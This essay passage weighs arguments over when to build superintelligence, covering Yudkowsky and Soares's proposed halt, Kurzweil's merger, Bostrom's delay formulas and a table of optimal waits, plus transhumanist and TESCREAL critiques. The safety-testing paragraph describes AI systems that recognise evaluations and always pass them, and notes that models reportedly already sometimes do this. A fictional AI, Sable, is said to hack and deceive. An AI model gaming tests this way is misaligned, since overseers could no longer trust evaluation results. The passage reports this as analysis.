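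Yudkowsky and Soares also want to make people smarter, but to a much smaller degree than Kurzweil does. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they propose raising researchers one or two steps above Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann and giving them years or decades to solve alignment. They call humans "pre-aligned", meaning that the most intelligent people have the same basic kindness as everyone else. The enhanced researchers would not have to stay sane while their minds grew millions of times larger, which is roughly what Kurzweil expects people to do by 2045.

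Yudkowsky and Soares admit that enhanced people might try to seize power. They would choose people who were already visibly altruistic, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with good incentives. Most importantly, they say none of this would work while AI development continues, because even the enhanced researchers would probably lose a race against companies that didn't care about alignment.

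Kurzweil expects AI to enhance people, while Yudkowsky and Soares want people to be enhanced first and then build superhuman AI. Kurzweil's order requires today's researchers to make superhuman AI safe without any enhancement. The other order requires biologists to enhance people without help from the most powerful AI, though Yudkowsky and Soares think carefully targeted biotech AI could speed up the work. The halt on AI development would also have to last until the biologists succeeded. Both orders are difficult, but if an enhancement programme failed, people would be roughly where they are now and could try again.

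Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, an essay on AI policy, supports merging with machines for a more modest reason. It argues that strict limits on AI would require unprecedented surveillance and coercion, and predicts that humanity will "roll the dice" instead. Merging faster might then help people keep some grasp on the world. This argument gives no reason to expect the first superhuman AI to be safe, but merging could still help if that AI turned out to be tolerable.

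### What a year's delay costs

Kurzweil's strongest reason for hurrying is that about 0.76 per cent of the world's population dies each year. By the earlier calculation, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.76 percentage points.

That calculation is slightly unfair to delay, because the people who die while everyone waits would have lived only if the AI had turned out well. Let *d* be the share of people who die during the delay, *p* the chance of extinction if a company launches a superintelligence now, and *q* the chance if it waits. A launch now leaves a share 1 − *p* of people alive on average, and a later launch leaves (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*). Waiting is better when

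*p* − *q* > *d*(1 − *q*)

If the risk now is 50 per cent, a year's delay has to reduce it by only 0.38 percentage points, and if it is 95 per cent, 0.04 points is enough. The more dangerous someone thinks AI is, the less she has to expect researchers to achieve in a year.

The calculation assumes a superintelligence would prevent every death as soon as it arrived. If it could prevent only half of them, the required reduction would halve. The calculation counts every death equally, whether the person is nine or ninety, because it assumes both would otherwise have gone on living. It also leaves out everyone not yet born. Someone who counts future generations will give much more weight to extinction, which would prevent them from existing, and will accept a much longer delay to avoid it.

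A less obvious assumption, which Kurzweil does not share, is that medicine would stop advancing during the delay. He expects longevity escape velocity between about 2029 and 2032, and superintelligent machines in the 2030s. If longevity escape velocity comes first, the delay will cause far fewer deaths, because most people will be able to wait for superintelligence. But a halt that begins before human-level AI could still prevent the medical progress he hopes for. His forecast is therefore a better argument for reaching human-level AI quickly than for going beyond it.

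### Bostrom's reply to Yudkowsky and Soares

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, has since analyzed in far more detail what would be lost by delaying it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he answers Yudkowsky and Soares's title by observing that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" too. He compares humanity to a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a player who put the gun down would be perfectly safe.

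He considers only people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. The average person has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, so that people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch gives people more years on average as long as

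(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of extinction below 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people would gain only 20 extra years, the limit in Bostrom's model falls to 33 per cent. If they keep the 1,400 years but value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the limit is 44 per cent. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the limit rises to 72 per cent.

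Adding up years also doesn't account for who gets them. If a hundred people each have 40 years left, they have 4,000 in total. A policy that was certain to kill 97 of them and give the other three 1,400 years each would raise the total to 4,200, so it would count as an improvement, though almost nobody would vote for it. Bostrom adds some risk aversion in later versions of his model, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

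The more useful part of the paper is about when to launch. Suppose that the risk starts at *p* and safety research reduces it by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. If *m* is the yearly chance of death now, *n* the chance after a successful launch, and *r* the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the best number of years to wait is

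(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)]

or zero if that comes out negative. With Bostrom's values of 1/40 for *m* and 1/1,400 for *n*, the formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years |

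Safety research that moves quickly soon removes most of the risk, and when it moves slowly, waiting achieves little unless the danger is extreme. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the remaining chance of extinction reaches 19 per cent, whatever the initial risk. That is an alarming level of risk at the end of a safety programme, and it results from treating ordinary death as a disaster that successful AI would almost abolish.

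Bostrom also overstates the harm of short delays. He models 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year, which implies about 200 million deaths in the first year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies 62 million, because most people alive today are fairly young and will die much later. If the yearly chance of death stayed at the current 0.76 per cent, the nine-year delay in the table would become twenty years. The death rate will rise as today's population ages, so the best answer is between nine and twenty years.

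Yudkowsky and Soares could accept Bostrom's formula and still want a halt. Suppose a thirty-year halt reduced the risk to 10 per cent. Even with Bostrom's high death rate, the average person alive today could expect another 616 years, including the years before the launch, compared with 42 years if AI were launched now at a 97 per cent risk. But someone who thinks the risk is already down to 50 per cent would expect 700 years from launching now, and should reject the halt. Launching now gives more expected years only if the current risk is below about 56 per cent, so on these numbers the disagreement is mostly about how dangerous AI is rather than how to weigh lives.

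### When the pause would do most good

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to reach AGI quickly and then perhaps pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to speed up once the real system exists, because researchers can run it under controlled conditions, look for faults and use its abilities in their work. He imagines very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that.

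Bostrom's pause, which happens in the laboratory after the dangerous machine has been built, is almost the reverse of what Yudkowsky and Soares advise. They think people should stop well before anyone has such a system, because whoever has it may be unable to control it.

His model of safety testing shows that a pass is much weaker evidence of safety if dangerous systems can recognize the test. He supposes that an AI's true chance of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50. A system with an 80 per cent risk fails each test 80 per cent of the time. If we ignore any safety work between tests, a single pass lowers the average estimate from 50 to about 20 per cent. But if the three most dangerous kinds of system recognize the test and always pass it, a pass leaves the estimate at 51 per cent. Schoen and colleagues found that models sometimes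 do this already.

Bostrom has other worries about pauses. A pause that comes too early may look pointless, which would make people less willing to pause again when it matters. An exemption for national security could move the research into the military. If chips and algorithms keep improving while large training runs stop, the end of the pause could bring a sudden and dangerous jump. A temporary pause could also become permanent because there is never a good day to end it, which Bostrom compares to someone who has decided to swim but keeps putting off getting into the cold water.

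MIRI's draft agreement addresses some of these problems by restricting research on algorithms and setting conditions for lifting the restrictions. The conditions may not do much to prevent the restrictions from becoming permanent, since the officials who judge whether experts agree that alignment is ready will always have a reason to wait another year.

Bostrom considers different kinds of pause and finds one relatively attractive, in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new enforcement system and ends automatically when a rival catches up, but present leads last only a few months. He also sees some scope for the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle. That would be stricter than the pacing Amodei proposed in September 2026 but much less strict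 than an open-ended halt.

The paper angered some of the people who had learned to fear AI from Bostrom. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #156 Part 2*, listed it under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" and called it highly disappointing. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, read it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was 58 and thought that the race to superintelligence might prevent him from reaching 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, older people should usually be more impatient than younger ones. For someone with a 5 per cent chance of dying next year, a year's delay has to make AI about 5 percentage points safer to be worth it. For a healthy 20-year-old, less than a tenth of a point is enough. (Both figures assume that the remaining risk is small.)

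Consent matters as well as age and self-interest. A patient agrees to the risks of heart surgery, whereas a few companies developing advanced AI would be imposing risks on eight billion people, including healthy people who had never asked for it.

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls Bostrom's paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* "a striking evolution" in his thinking since 2014. He has changed the question he asks at least as much as his answer. When he posted the paper on a discussion forum, he wrote in a preface that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimizing existential risk, but had set it aside and might never write it. That analysis would count the future generations that extinction would prevent. In 2003 he argued that, on such a view, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

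In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison to support acceleration and forget the qualifications. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it could be one part of a more complicated view and was worth studying separately. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but a government that relied on the surgery comparison alone would be acting on only part of his analysis.

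### Transhumanists who answered the 2025 book

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. One transhumanist review, Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* (2025), defends building smarter-than-human AI on grounds other than Kurzweil's merger of humans with AI. The reviewer, who has followed Yudkowsky since the Extropians' mailing list of the 1990s, quotes his youthful declaration that people's sole responsibility was to produce something smarter than themselves, and prefers the younger Yudkowsky to the present one.

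The reviewer agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that people can't align a superintelligence, and goes further, saying that nobody could impose values on beings so much more intelligent. The reviewer thinks something smarter will eventually replace humanity anyway, and chooses to think of these successors as grandchildren. In the reviewer's view, a superintelligence should have a wider range of values than people do, with room for compassion. The reviewer doesn't want people to die suddenly, but compares the danger to being shot by a stranger, which could happen any day but doesn't stop people from going outside.

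The comparison works only because the chance of a stranger shooting you is tiny. If it were 5 per cent every time you left the house, you would stay at home. Yudkowsky and Soares answer a similar hope about compassion with a parable that Soares wrote in 2023. In the parable, an AI kills everyone, takes apart the stars and fills the galaxies with puppet shows. No two shows are alike, so the AI's goals are complex, but nobody is there to watch and the AI feels nothing. A wide range of values can leave out kindness, and a superintelligence that left it out would not produce anything the reviewer would recognize as grandchildren.

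Yudkowsky and Soares also describe themselves as "fellow technophiles" who would welcome minds very unlike human ones, so the dispute is less about loyalty to the human species than it first appears. The reviewer is willing to trust whatever mind arrives, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect such a mind to destroy alien civilizations as readily as ours. Kurzweil would presumably dislike both answers, since he wants people now alive to become the superintelligence themselves.

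The AI developer Ben Goertzel has also argued with Yudkowsky since the late 1990s. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel recalls that in 2000 Yudkowsky visited Webmind, the New York company where Goertzel was trying to build AGI, to persuade it to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. That same year, Yudkowsky founded an institute to build a superhuman AI himself. If Goertzel remembers the visit correctly, Yudkowsky was already worried about other people's AI projects in 2000, when he was still hopeful about his own.

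John Clark, who was on a mailing list with Yudkowsky and Goertzel in the 1990s, agreed with Goertzel in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong* (2025). He quoted Goertzel as conceding that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause extinction, but complaining that "the leap from uncertainty to 'everybody dies' represents a tremendous failure of imagination". Yudkowsky and Soares do give reasons for the leap, so the complaint works better as an objection to how confident they are.

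### Two camps or one ideology?

Some critics see little difference between people who promise an AI paradise and people who warn of an AI apocalypse, and place both in the same tradition. In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, singularitarianism, rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and two related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements share members, money and ideas, that some of those ideas go back to twentieth-century eugenics, and that together the movements drive the race to build AGI.

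Much of this history is right. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky founded a conference together, Thiel helped fund Yudkowsky's institute, and both camps still hope that people will one day become far more than human. But this shared origin doesn't make Yudkowsky's argument false or Kurzweil's forecasts true.

In *The Simulation That Failed*, Cogburn says techno-optimists and longtermists both assume that AI will someday have human-level general intelligence, and he questions whether it can. He challenges functionalism, the theory that what makes something a mind is what it does, not what it is made of. Without functionalism, he argues, uploading a mind to a computer makes no sense.

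This is a serious problem for Kurzweil, who wants most of a person's thinking to happen in a data centre and still be hers. It is a much smaller problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, because a machine could outwit people without having a mind in Cogburn's sense. Sable has to plan, hack and deceive, but it doesn't have to feel anything, and Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that a real superintelligence might not be conscious.

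Cogburn also complains that warnings about AI takeover make AI seem more powerful than it is, and divert resources from people who need help now. The first effect is real, and companies have sometimes found it good for business. But Kurzweil wants companies to keep developing more capable AI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to make that a crime. A critic who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, and who objects to the money and electricity companies spend pursuing it, has more reason than Kurzweil to support that ban.
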